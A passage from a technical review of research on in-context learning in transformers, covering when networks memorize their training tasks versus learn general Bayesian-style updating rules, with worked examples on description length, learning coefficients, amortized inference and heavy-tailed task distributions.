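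Capacity does not explain the threshold either, because the feedforward part could memorize up to 50,000 items when trained on its own. Nguyen and Reddy add that capacity may still matter in other settings. Their result is compatible with a weaker version of the description-length argument. Memorization is slow because each additional item has to change the weights, while the copying procedure is the same for any number of items. This resembles the model by Hubinger and colleagues, in which training divides a limited budget among all the instances. But training ends up with the solution it finds sooner, which need not be the one with the shorter description.

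### Two thresholds in one network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for both explanations in a single setting. Each task is a Markov chain, a random process that moves among ten states, with a table that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current one. A two-layer transformer trained on sequences from K chains could either identify which chain had produced a sequence and use the table it had stored for that chain, or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

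The network memorized when trained on fewer than about 94 chains and learned the general method first when trained on more. Two further experiments tested whether this threshold came from a race between memorizing and learning the general method. Slowing the learning of the general method, without changing what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorization by giving the network the identity of the chain raised the threshold about tenfold.

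With more than 94 chains but fewer than about 7,000, the network first learned the general method and then switched to memorizing the chains, which lowered its training loss but made it worse on new ones. The switch took longer as the number of chains grew, and the researchers extrapolated this delay to estimate the upper threshold of 7,000. A separate extrapolation, based on the share of chains that the network memorized, gave about 5,000. They attribute the threshold to the network's limited ability to store and retrieve the tables. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that retrieves the tables reduced the threshold tenfold.

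The thresholds are consistent with the network's likely storage capacity. Each chain has 90 independent probabilities, so a list of 94 chains contains 8,460 numbers and a list of 7,000 contains 630,000. A two-layer transformer of this width has about 100,000 weights if its layers have the usual proportions. The network therefore had ample room for the list at the lower threshold but too little at the upper one, at least if it stored each probability separately.

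Gibson and colleagues also traced the network's computations and found that when it memorizes, it encodes each pair of neighboring states, averages the results into one vector, and uses that vector to retrieve the right probabilities. When they took this vector from one sequence and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the chain the vector came from. Further tests suggested that the vector represents the posterior probabilities of the stored chains. A trained transformer can therefore contain a hypothesis list and an updating rule, as earlier theory had shown to be possible.

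In the general method, the network finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came after them, without storing a list of chains or searching through one. This method needs longer sequences to predict well, because the network has to estimate all the probabilities instead of identifying a chain it has already learned.

### Generalizing on the way to memorizing

The description-length argument treats the memorizing and generalizing predictors as two separate programs. Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the generalizing predictor is approximately an unfinished version of the memorizing one. They studied the regression task with kernel regression, which compares each new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. Unlike a transformer, it can't learn new internal features.

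Turnbull and Simon break the memorizing predictor down into polynomial terms. The simplest term multiplies the new input by the average of the training tasks. A term of degree three multiplies each earlier input by its target, adds up the products, and multiplies the new input by the total. In the one-dimensional example above, the total is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.5, which is the true slope (0.3) times the sum of the squared inputs (5). The total therefore contains an estimate of the task, even if the task is not in the pool. Higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the pool and pull the estimate toward the nearest stored task.

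Kernel regression learns the low-degree terms from less data. As the data increase, it first predicts from the average task, then comes close to ridge regression, and finally memorizes the pool. Earlier solvable models could not show this last stage because their simplified form of attention cannot represent the memorizing predictor.

On this account, the number of tasks matters mainly because a large random pool resembles the normal distribution it came from, so the higher-degree terms are small and leave little to memorize. Turnbull and Simon tested this by constructing a pool of only four tasks in three dimensions, with an average of zero and an equal spread in every direction. A network with fixed internal features generalized almost perfectly from this pool and did not memorize it even after a billion training sequences. A list of the four tasks is only 12 numbers long, so a preference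 for short programs would almost certainly have led to memorization.

They found a similar effect in ordinary transformers with 12 layers. All the pools contained 256 tasks in eight dimensions but differed in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. With a typical pool, the transformer generalized first and then memorized. With 30% of the usual kurtosis, it generalized for longer, and with zero kurtosis it was still generalizing when training ended. A list of 256 tasks takes about the same space in each case, so its length can't explain the difference.

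Simplicity still matters, since the method learns simple polynomials before complicated ones. But simplicity here refers to the order in which training picks up the terms, and program length in bits may rank the solutions differently. This explanation also predicts that generalization is temporary, because enough training should eventually produce the memorizing predictor.

Raventós and colleagues had found that, below the threshold, their small transformers moved toward ridge regression early in training and away from it later, and that the turning point came later for larger pools. Above the threshold, the networks kept moving toward ridge regression even when training lasted four times as long. They might have turned away with still longer training. The Markov-chain experiments suggest another possibility, that a network with too little room for the list never turns away. Turnbull and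 Simon limit their theory to linear regression with normally distributed inputs and do not try to show that it holds for other tasks.

### The range of the training tasks

Because a pool can contain many tasks that are all alike, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how widely the tasks were spread. Their regression vectors were ten-dimensional and had length one, so each was a point on a sphere. Training used only the vectors within a chosen angle of a fixed direction, where 90 degrees covers half the sphere and 180 degrees covers all of it.

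When the angle was less than about 120 degrees, the transformer did well on the part of the sphere it had trained on and worse elsewhere. Above 120 degrees, it did about equally well everywhere, including on vectors nearly opposite the center of the training region. Adding noise to the targets moved the transition to about 135 degrees. A Bayesian predictor with the training region as its prior would give no probability to tasks outside it, so the network had learned a broader prior than its training data required.

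A preference for short programs could explain this, because a program for the whole sphere doesn't need to specify the training region. In ten dimensions, the region within 120 degrees covers about 94% of the sphere, so knowing its boundary saves at most 0.09 bits per sequence. The region within 45 degrees covers less than 1%, and knowing its boundary can save up to 7 bits. The boundary is therefore worth learning mainly when the region is small. But the transition stayed near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where the region covers only 75% of the sphere and knowing its boundary can save about 0.4 bits. A fixed trade-off between program length and fit would probably have moved the transition.

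Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 transformers on different combinations of range and number of tasks. With few tasks, the networks failed on new tasks even inside the training region. With many tasks from a narrow range, they handled new tasks inside the region but not outside it, and with many tasks from a wide range they handled both. The angle at which networks began to handle tasks outside the region did not depend on their depth. The transition also appeared in a classification task and in regression on the outputs of small neural networks, though in one version of the regression task it came at about 60 degrees.

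### Short rules and fast answers

In the regression and Markov-chain experiments, the rule that generates the tasks is always short. One line of code can draw a regression vector from a normal distribution or a random transition table for a Markov chain. A direct test of the break-even condition would lengthen this rule at a fixed number of tasks, for example by adding arbitrary exceptions. If program length matters, networks should then keep relying on a memorized list of tasks at larger pool sizes.

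The general answer is also easy to compute in these experiments. Ridge regression needs a few matrix operations, and the general method for Markov chains only counts transitions. Conjunctions with "no" examples have an equally short generator but no known fast method for exact updating. These experiments can't show whether a network would still switch from its list of training tasks to the general procedure if that procedure were short but slow.

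## Estimates of how networks trade program length against fit

With enough tasks, a program that generates them is shorter than one that lists them, but the predictor that memorizes the list encodes each training sequence in slightly fewer bits. The total saving grows with the number of training sequences, while each program's length counts only once.

### When a long list pays for itself

Let K_mem and K_gen be the lengths of the two programs, and let δ be the number of extra bits that the generalizing predictor needs for each training sequence. After n sequences, a two-part code favors the generalizing predictor as long as

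K_mem − K_gen > n × δ

Suppose the memorizing program stores a list of 1,024 tasks at 128 bits each, or 131,072 bits in total, while the generalizing program needs no list but takes 4,000 bits of extra code. The generalizing program is then 127,072 bits shorter. If memorizing saves 0.01 bits per sequence in encoding the data, it makes up the difference after 127,072 / 0.01 sequences, or about 12.7 million.

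The switch comes much sooner when δ is larger. In the regression task of Raventós and colleagues, δ is at least 12 bits for a pool of 1,024 tasks, so the list's better fit makes up for its extra length within 10,600 sequences. δ is as small as 0.01 bits only when the two predictors make almost identical predictions, for example because the pool is enormous or the sequences are very short.

A larger pool of tasks delays the switch because it lengthens the list and narrows the gap in fit. With 16,384 tasks, the list takes 2.1 million bits and δ may be as low as 8, so the switch could take 262,000 sequences, about 25 times as many as with 1,024 tasks.

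Real networks take far longer than this to memorize the tasks. With 2^15 tasks, storing the list would shorten the total description within about 600,000 sequences, but the eight-layer transformer of Raventós and colleagues had not memorized a pool of that size after 128 million. A plain two-part code therefore does not describe training.

### Prequential coding and the length of the learner

The next-element loss includes only the bits needed to encode the data, not the length of the network's program. Elmoznino and colleagues treat the loss on a dataset D as the length L(D; T) of a prequential code, in which a learning algorithm T predicts each item from the earlier ones and then learns from it.

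This code has no separate part for the model, but the learner's poor early predictions make it longer. Take the earlier example of 10,000 binary digits, of which 2,000 are 1s. A learner could estimate the probability that the next digit is a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of digits so far plus two. The code then takes about 7,226 bits, the same as the two-part code that first states the number of 1s.

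Minimizing the next-element loss therefore rewards a learner that fits simple models to each dataset. To test this, Elmoznino and colleagues trained two transformers of the same design, one to predict unseen points and the other to predict points it had already seen. With little data, the first predicted new points better. On noisy curves with 15 points, it found simpler curves close to the true ones, while the second fitted the noise with high-degree polynomial terms. With plenty of data, their errors were the same.

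The full length is L(D; T) + K(T), where K(T) is the length of the learner. For a hand-written algorithm such as gradient descent, K(T) is small enough to ignore, but in a trained transformer it includes any prior encoded in the weights.

Training on many datasets doesn't keep the learner from memorizing a finite pool of tasks. A list of 1,024 regression tasks takes 131,072 bits, but the loss doesn't penalize that length, and a process that only minimized the loss would end up with the list for any finite pool.

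Any pressure to shorten the posterior map must therefore come from outside the loss, perhaps from a bias toward simple functions or from limited capacity. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that the transformers that Raventós and colleagues studied may have lacked the capacity to store a complicated prior and learned a simpler, broader one instead. They leave methods for minimizing the learner's own complexity to future work.

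They also give an example of a learner that did not transfer. In the game Mastermind, a player guesses a hidden code and learns how many digits are right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was given the rules and some example guesses and had to predict the response to a new guess. It did worse than a baseline that used only the frequencies of past responses, while a small transformer trained on Mastermind did well.

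### A formula with three fitted parameters

Wurgaft and colleagues tried to measure the trade-off by applying Bayes' rule to the two predictors themselves. Each predictor has a prior that falls as its complexity rises, and a likelihood that depends on how well it fits the training data. The result is a formula for η, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the memorizing predictor:

η = γ × n^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

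ΔL is the gap between the two predictors' average losses on the training data, in nats, and n is the amount of training. The parameters α, β and γ are adjustable. If α is 0, β and γ are 1, and ΔL is measured per sequence, then η changes sign exactly where the two-part code switches to memorizing, so the fitted values show how far a network departs from that code.

The parameter α reduces the value of extra training. In practice, a network's loss falls as a power of the amount of training. The paper derives from this that n units of training count as only γ × n^(1−α) units for an ideal Bayesian learner. If α is 0.5, four times as much training provides only twice as much evidence. The factor γ accounts for details such as the number of sequences per training step.

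A β below 1 shrinks large differences in the complexity penalty. In the example with 131,072 and 4,000 bits, a β of 0.5 reduces the difference from 127,072 to √131,072 − √4,000, or about 299. If memorizing saves 0.01 bits per sequence, the switch comes after about 30,000 sequences instead of 12.7 million. Setting α to 0.5 as well moves it to about 890 million. These values are only illustrative, but they show that β can make memorization start earlier while α delays it.

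The formula also predicts the network's output. The memorizing predictor gets a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(−η)) and the generalizing predictor gets the rest. At η = 0 the output is a plain average of the two, and at η = 3 the memorizing predictor has 95% of the weight.

Kolmogorov complexity, K, is uncomputable, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it by compression. They bundled the Python code for each predictor with any numbers it needs, such as the full list of tasks, and removed the comments. They then compressed each bundle with four standard programs and took the smallest result. The estimate omits the PyTorch library, since both predictors call the same functions from it. They note that some of these functions may be easier for a transformer to carry out than others.

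### Three settings and 72 maps

The experiments covered three kinds of task. In the first, each task is an urn with its own mixture of 8, 12 or 16 types of ball, and the network predicts the next ball drawn. The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each type and divides by the new total. If there are eight types and three of the first eight balls were red, it gives red a probability of (3 + 1) / (8 + 8), or 25%. The memorizing predictor compares the counts with every urn from training.

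The second kind of task was linear regression. The third was a noisy version of the labeling task that Nguyen and Reddy studied, in which a network either recalls an item's label from training or copies it from the sequence.

For each combination of sequence length, task dimension and network width, Wurgaft and colleagues trained 11 transformers on pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks. They tested each one throughout training to make a map with pool size on one axis and training time on the other. For each of the 72 maps, they fitted the three parameters to 80% of the cells and kept the rest for checking.

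The formula matched the networks closely. In regression, it explained about 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on average (mean R² of 0.97). The mean rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the mean agreement was 0.92 for the labeling task. The researchers also measured how close each network was to one predictor relative to the other. They did not use this measure to fit the formula, and its correlation with the formula's weights was 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings.

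Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without β, the penalty for program length was much too strong, and without α, memorization came too quickly. In the fit, the long delay before memorization therefore comes from the low value of extra training sequences, not from an unusually heavy penalty for program length.

The held-out cells come from the same maps as the fitted ones, so they test whether the formula can fill gaps between known cases. They are a weaker test of whether parameters fitted in one setting would carry over to another, because the three parameters are fitted separately for each map.

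### How long generalization lasts

With pools of intermediate size, a network often generalizes early in training and later turns to memorizing, a pattern called transient generalization. The formula explains it as a simple program winning at first because there is little evidence against it, and losing once enough evidence has built up. Setting η to zero gives the time of the switch:

n* = [ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

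If α and β are both 0.5 and the list is much longer than the generalizing program, doubling the pool multiplies the numerator by about 1.4. With the outer exponent of 2, this alone would double the time, but a larger pool also shrinks ΔL, so the time more than doubles. The formula therefore predicts that the time to the switch grows faster than the number of tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on the urns. They trained networks for 100,000 steps on pools of up to 128 urns, for 2 million steps on 256 urns, and for 10 million on 512. The time networks took to switch to memorization did grow faster than the number of urns, but in the last two switches they moved toward memorization more slowly than the formula predicted.

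Getting this close required a learning rate that shrank during training. At a constant rate, some networks stalled at a mixture of the two predictors, although by the formula they should eventually memorize completely. In regression, shrinking the learning rate worked when the rate first rose over 500 steps but failed when it first rose over 5,000.

These results change how to interpret the threshold that Raventós and colleagues reported, above which their transformers seemed to move only toward ridge regression. In the regression runs of Wurgaft and colleagues, networks with 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to both predictors during training, but faster toward the memorizing one. The threshold may therefore be the pool size above which the switch to memorizing takes longer than anyone trains a network. That time goes to infinity as ΔL approaches zero.

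The complexity penalty also depended on network size. Wider feedforward layers led to more memorization, and the fitted β fell exponentially with their width. If this holds more generally, larger networks need more varied data to keep generalizing for as long. The evidence is thin, since the paper's training settings list only three widths (32, 256 and 512 units). Raventós and colleagues found that widening their larger transformer did not change its threshold.

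### Complexity measured in the weights

Compression measures the complexity of a predictor's Python code, but a transformer has to implement the predictor in weights. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measures the complexity of the trained network itself, using the local learning coefficient. This quantity comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings produce the same behavior.

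The learning coefficient describes how precisely the weights have to be set. In a network with two weights and loss w1² + w2², the settings with loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. The coefficient is the exponent of ε, which is 1. If the loss is only w1², the second weight can take any value, so the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and the coefficient is one half. Each weight that must have an exact value adds a half, and a weight that doesn't matter adds nothing, so the coefficient works as a count of effective parameters.

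Suppose training were exact Bayesian inference over the weights. For a large number of samples n, the theory gives each solution a score of about

n × loss + λ × ln n

where λ is the coefficient and the lowest score wins. A simple solution with a higher loss can therefore win at first and lose later. For example, if a memorizing solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a coefficient 100 higher, it takes over after about 117,000 samples. The three ways of weighing complexity against fit differ mainly in how each side grows.

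| Approach | Measure of complexity | Penalty for complexity | Weight of the gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part code | Program length | Fixed | n |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Compressed size of code and data | Fixed, after raising each size to a fitted power | γ × n^(1−α) |
| Carroll and colleagues | Local learning coefficient | Grows as ln n | n |

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on the regression task, with pools of 1 to 32,768 tasks. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up memorizing, those with 182 or 256 finished between memorizing and ridge regression, and those with 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. In networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose as the networks memorized.

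To estimate the coefficient, the researchers let a random process move the weights near their trained values and measured the average rise in loss. For very small task pools, the memorizing networks had a lower coefficient than the ridge networks, so memorizing was simpler and more accurate, and training led directly to it. The memorizing networks' coefficient rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge networks at roughly the pool sizes where transience first appeared.

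By this measure, ridge regression is about as complex as memorizing a few tasks. If program length alone explained the thresholds of Raventós and colleagues, ridge regression would have to take millions of bits in a transformer, which now seems unlikely. The comparison is rough because the coefficient does not measure program length in bits.

Above 32 tasks, the estimated coefficient of the memorizing networks stopped rising, although the list of tasks kept getting longer. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these networks may have approximated the memorizing predictor incompletely. They could not measure a memorizing solution for the large pools because no network learned one. The theory implies that ridge regression should always eventually be replaced by memorization, but above the threshold this never happened in their runs. They do not settle on an explanation, but list four possible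 ones: limited capacity, too little training, loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference.

### Rival explanations of the same fit

According to both studies, complexity and loss trade off during training, but the close fit of the three-parameter formula does not establish that program length is the cause. Within a map, almost all the variation in the formula's complexity term comes from the length of the list, which grows in proportion to the pool. For large pools, K_mem^β is therefore roughly proportional to the number of tasks raised to the power β. Any other obstacle to memorization that grows as a power of the number of tasks would fit in much the same way. Nguyen and Reddy found that memorization time, one such obstacle, grew as the number of items to the power 0.7.

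A test could separate these explanations by keeping the number of tasks fixed and changing the length of the list, for instance by restricting each number in a regression vector to a few values. Turnbull and Simon came close to the reverse test with their pools of equal size and different kurtosis. A formula based on list length and loss can explain the memorization times for those pools only if the loss gap also differed substantially.

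The estimate of K also has problems. Computers usually generate random numbers from a short program and a starting value. If the pools were generated this way, a program could rebuild any of them in perhaps 10,000 or 20,000 bits, so the true Kolmogorov complexity of the list would hardly grow with the number of tasks. Ordinary compression programs can't find such a short program, and presumably neither can gradient descent. The formula therefore depends on a particular kind of compressed length, which may not be similar to a network's own measure of simplicity.

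In the labeling task with 16-dimensional items, the memorizing and generalizing programs compressed to about the same size for small pools, and their losses were also close. The formula therefore favored neither strongly, but the transformers memorized. Copying a label from the sequence seems to be harder for a transformer than the length of its Python code suggests. Wurgaft and colleagues restored a good fit by multiplying the estimated size of the generalizing code by five in three conditions. Because they chose this correction after seeing the results, it weakens the claim that the formula has only three free parameters.

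Using two predictors also limits the test. The formula does not apply at the start of training, when a network resembles neither predictor, so the researchers excluded this stage using a cutoff on the error. Park and colleagues identified four strategies in earlier work on Markov chains. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their approach to accommodate these but have not shown that it does.

Another difficulty is that the formula gives the two predictors fixed weights for a given network, regardless of the input sequence. With the earlier pool of slopes 1 and −1 and a new task with slope 0.3, the memorizing predictor estimates 1.00 and the generalizing predictor 0.29. At η = 0 the formula predicts an estimate of 0.64. A learner uncertain between the two priors would also use the examples to decide between them. With a noise variance of 0.25, these examples favor the generalizing prior by about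 56 to 1, so the learner's estimate would be about 0.30. The paper evaluates the formula only on tasks from the training pool, where the two approaches are harder to tell apart, and leaves new tasks to future work.

Even a perfect match in outputs would not show which mechanism produced them. An intermediate prediction could come from two circuits whose outputs the network adds, as in Nguyen and Reddy's model, or from one unfinished computation, as Turnbull and Simon propose. Wurgaft and colleagues describe their account as top-down and do not claim to explain how training produces the trade-off.

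### Posteriors recovered from generated sequences

Different posteriors can also lead to the same predictions. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example with two regression coefficients and a single data point. Under one prior the posterior has a single peak, and under another it has several, but both have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), so they give the same average prediction for any new input. Raventós and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues both compared average predictions in regression, so their tests could miss such a difference.

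Aswadi and colleagues recover a network's posterior by having it continue a sequence many times. Suppose a network trained on coin flips receives 32 flips, 5 of them heads. It predicts the next flip, a computer draws a result from that prediction and adds it to the sequence, and this repeats until the sequence is long. The share of heads in the finished sequence is one sample from the network's posterior for the coin's bias. Many continuations of the same 32 flips give the whole distribution, which closely matched the exact posterior in this test. Starting from an empty sequence gives the prior instead.

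In urns, linear regression and Markov chains, the method reproduced both the effect of task diversity and transient generalization. As the task pool grew, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing posterior toward the generalizing one. At intermediate pool sizes, it came close to the generalizing posterior early in training and then shifted to the memorizing one. For urns with sequences of 16 draws, the effect of pool size was visible in the recovered posteriors but not in the predictions.

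This supports the description of the two phases but does not test the three-parameter formula. It also depends on conditions that Aswadi and colleagues could not verify for trained networks, roughly that the order of the generated observations does not matter in the long run. In regression with 8 training tasks, the recovered posterior for a new task matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing predictor, and this result is unexplained. Either the method's conditions fail in that case, or the network does something that a formula with only these two predictors cannot describe.

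## Whether real training data meets the condition

The training data must contain more tasks than a network can usefully list, a short rule must generate those tasks, and few of them can recur often enough to be worth memorizing. In the regression and urn experiments, researchers met this condition by choosing the number of tasks and writing the rule themselves. Simulated datasets meet it almost by definition. Human text and the statements that would train Bengio's Scientist AI are much harder cases.

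### One network for many statistical models

In amortized inference, the simulator is the short generator. It usually draws a new hypothesis for every dataset, so tasks rarely recur. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained a network with 4.55 million weights for 100,000 steps on freshly simulated tasks. If each step combined four batches of 32, the network saw 12.8 million tasks. Storing even one 16-bit number per task would take about 205 million bits, but the weights hold only 146 million at 32 bits each. The network can't have stored every task, so its success on new ones must come from something more general.

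Most such networks work for only one statistical model and must be retrained for a new prior or likelihood. Ko and Domke's network takes a description of the model along with the data, and it covers a family of models with up to 16 unknown quantities, up to 256 observations, three types of prior and four types of likelihood.

Its design starts from a case in which Bayes' rule reduces to addition. Suppose an unknown number has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. One instrument measures it as 2 with a noise variance of 1, and a better instrument measures it as 3 with a noise variance of 0.5. The prior and the two measurements each contribute a precision, which is one divided by the variance, and that precision times the mean or measured value. The precisions are 1, 1 and 2, which add up to 4, and the products are 0, 2 and 6, which add up to 8. The posterior therefore has a mean of 8/4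 = 2 and a variance of 1/4.

Most models have no such exact summaries. The network therefore learns to summarize each source, uses attention to adjust each summary based on the others, adds the summaries and converts the sum into a normal distribution. When Ko and Domke replaced the attention stage with plain addition, the error in the posterior mean rose from 0.053 to 0.290, although this change also made the network smaller.

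Because the network receives the prior and the likelihood as input, its weights don't have to contain a hypothesis space. They hold an updating rule and a small input module, called an adapter, for each type of prior or likelihood. This is about as close as a trained network comes to holding only an updating rule. A new type of likelihood still requires new weights. Ko and Domke added a likelihood for counts by training one new adapter for about five hours on a graphics processor, with the rest of the network unchanged. The error in the posterior mean was 0.117, compared with 0.079 when they retrained the whole network.

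One pass through the network takes about 15 milliseconds. On simulated problems from the training family, its errors were of the same order as those from fitting a normal approximation to each problem separately, and its 90% intervals contained the true value 87.5% of the time. Ko and Domke can also correct the output by importance sampling, which draws candidate values from the network's posterior and weights each one by prior times likelihood, divided by the density the network gave it. With 500 million candidates, the corrected answers on 12 real datasets were closer to long Monte Carlo runs than those of any competing method at its largest budget. Much of that accuracy comes from the correction, which uses Bayes' rule as written out by programmers.

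### Changes in size, design and prior

The formula for the two mirrored coins works as well for 1,000 flips as for three. Ko and Domke's network was trained on datasets of up to 256 observations. Its 90% intervals contained the true value 91% of the time with up to 400 observations, but only 57% of the time with up to 1,024. The network probably learned a computation that is accurate only near the sizes it was trained on. The normal shape of its output is an unlikely cause, since posteriors over a fixed number of unknowns usually become more normal as data accumulate. Its direct predictions also got worse when there were more than 16 unknowns.

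A network can stop working when the layout of the data changes. *Divide-and-conquer* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies the drift diffusion model, a theory of quick decisions in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. A network trained on experiments with three conditions can't take data from an experiment with four, because the inputs and outputs have different sizes. Wu and colleagues instead train a network on pairs of conditions, split a larger experiment into pairs that share no trials, and combine the posteriors.

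The split loses no information, because the model treats trials as independent, so the likelihoods of the pairs multiply to give the likelihood of the whole experiment. With three pairs, the product of the posteriors counts the prior three times, so the method divides by the prior squared. The combining step is approximate and works best when the separate posteriors are close to normal. In simulations, the method was about as accurate as Monte Carlo sampling and took several orders of magnitude less computation. Here the researchers, not the training, supplied the general rule for combining evidence.

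To limit the loss of accuracy when real data differ from the simulations, *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner, 2026) uses a check that doesn't require knowing the correct posterior. Under Bayes' rule, prior times likelihood divided by posterior equals P(D), which is the same for every hypothesis. For the flips AAB, coin 1 gives 0.064/0.8 = 0.08 and coin 2 gives 0.016/0.2 = 0.08. If a network answered 0.7 and 0.3, the ratios would be 0.091 and 0.053, and because they differ, the answer must be wrong.

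Mishra and colleagues trained networks to reduce this mismatch on real data, which improved the networks' posteriors. But a network adapted to one group of datasets after another could lose accuracy on the earlier groups. They limited this forgetting by replaying some of the old data or by restricting changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier groups. If one updating rule served all the datasets, correcting it for one group should generally help with the others. The forgetting suggests that the network's approximation was at least partly specific to each group, although gradient descent could also damage a general rule.

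Training can fail to find a short program even when that program fits the data nearly perfectly. In one experiment by Shreshtth and colleagues, every task used one of K fixed regression vectors with 20 coefficients, and a network had to recover the vector from 10 to 30 noisy examples. They compared two networks with ridge regression applied to each task separately. The Deep Sets network adds up separate summaries of the examples, and the Set Transformer also lets the examples interact.

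| Vectors (K) | Error, ridge | Error, Deep Sets | Error, Set Transformer | Coverage of 95% intervals, Deep Sets | Coverage of 95% intervals, Set Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.03 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 0.10 | 93% | 98% |
| 50 | 4.82 | 6.24 | 2.37 | 32% | 62% |

With 50 vectors, Deep Sets did worse than ridge regression, and the intervals of both networks were far too narrow. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which reports network errors one to two orders of magnitude below ridge regression's. A list of 50 vectors takes only 1,000 numbers, or 16,000 bits. Random vectors like these lie so far apart that ten examples almost always identify the right one, so the memorizing predictor would have an error close to zero. Neither network learned that predictor or one equally good.

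When there is no simulator, a network has to learn its prior from a collection of related real datasets. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, note that networks of this kind, called neural processes, do poorly when the collection is small. The same weights hold both the prior and the inference procedure, so a user can't stop the prior from overfitting without also weakening the inference. Their model keeps the two in separate sets of weights, so a user can fix part of the prior by hand. This separates the generator from the updating rule, as the description-length argument does.

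### TabPFN and random programs

Some simulators are designed to provide a much broader prior than any single statistical model does. TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network for tabular data. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, attributes its abilities mainly to pretraining on a large distribution of synthetic tasks, not to an architecture specialized for tables. With some preparation of the inputs, the same learned prior also works for forecasting time series and competes with well-tuned specialized networks on some graph problems.

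This breadth is a disadvantage when the exact model is known. Ko and Domke compared their network, which is given a description of the model, with a method that gives a frozen 2025 version of TabPFN simulated examples from the model. TabPFN has to infer from the examples what the description states. Its error in the posterior mean was 0.242 with 1,000 examples and 0.130 with 10,000, compared with 0.053 for their network. It took 13 and 115 seconds per problem, respectively, while their network took less than one.

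The broadest prior covers every sequence that a computer can generate. A simulator can sample from it by feeding random bits to a universal computer, which can run any program, and recording the output. The generator is little more than an interpreter with a time limit, yet programs of exactly 1,000 bits alone provide 2^1,000 candidate hypotheses. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on such data and took the results as evidence that networks can learn universal prediction strategies.

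The target was Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. No program can compute it exactly. With a time limit it becomes computable, but the obvious method runs every program, which is far slower than testing every conjunction over 100 attributes. Data from random programs therefore meets the condition on the generator better than any other data, but the short updating rule is too slow to use. Anything a network learns from this data must be a faster approximation, and nobody has the exact posterior to compare it with.

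### Text and tasks of unequal frequency

Nobody knows how many tasks a collection of human text contains, partly because the number depends on what counts as a task. Translating from French, completing a recipe and inferring a writer's profession from a letter could each be one task or thousands. Task frequencies are also heavy-tailed, meaning that some kinds of text appear millions of times and others only a handful of times, but the rare kinds together make up a substantial share.

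When some tasks are more common than others, the choice between a list and a generator is separate for each task. Suppose a million tasks appear in 100 million training sequences, and each task's frequency is proportional to one divided by its rank. The most common task then appears about 7 million times and the rarest about 7 times. If storing a task takes 128 bits and saves 8 bits each time the task appears, storing it shortens the total description once the task appears more than 16 times. The 434,000 most common tasks appear that often and account for 94% of the sequences. For the other 566,000, a general procedure gives the shorter description.

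The shortest total description in this example therefore combines a long list for the common tasks with a generator for the rest. The generator shortens the total only if it saves more bits on the remaining 6% of the data, about 6 million sequences, than it takes to describe. Text probably favors storage even more, because so much of it depends on names, dates, idioms and other facts that no short rule produces. Any program that predicts text well has to store many of these, however good its updating rule is.

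Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, analyze how heavy tails affect a network that learns from examples in its input. One of their theorems bounds the distance between the posterior and the true task. The main term of the bound is proportional to the logarithm of one over the prior density at the true task, divided by the number of examples, so it depends strongly on how much probability the prior gives to unusual tasks.

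Suppose each task is a single number. For a task five standard deviations from the average, the logarithm is 13.4 under a normal prior and 7.0 under a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, which has much heavier tails. It therefore takes almost twice as many examples under the normal prior to make this term equally small. For a task one standard deviation from the average, the logarithm is slightly smaller under the normal prior, at 1.4 against 1.8.

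Another theorem bounds the gap between the loss on the training tasks and the loss on new ones. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. It grows as the tails get heavier. For a guarantee that holds with 99.9% probability, it contains a factor of about 32 for the Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom and about 2 for one with ten, though other factors also depend on the tails. Strong dependence between successive observations, which is normal in text, also raises the number of tasks needed.

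Azizian and Hasan tested these predictions on transformers. In linear regression with unlimited training tasks, networks trained on heavier-tailed distributions did better on tasks far from the average and worse on those near it. With few training tasks, that advantage disappeared. In an experiment on random processes with long memory, cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when dependence on the past was strong but barely changed it when dependence was weak.

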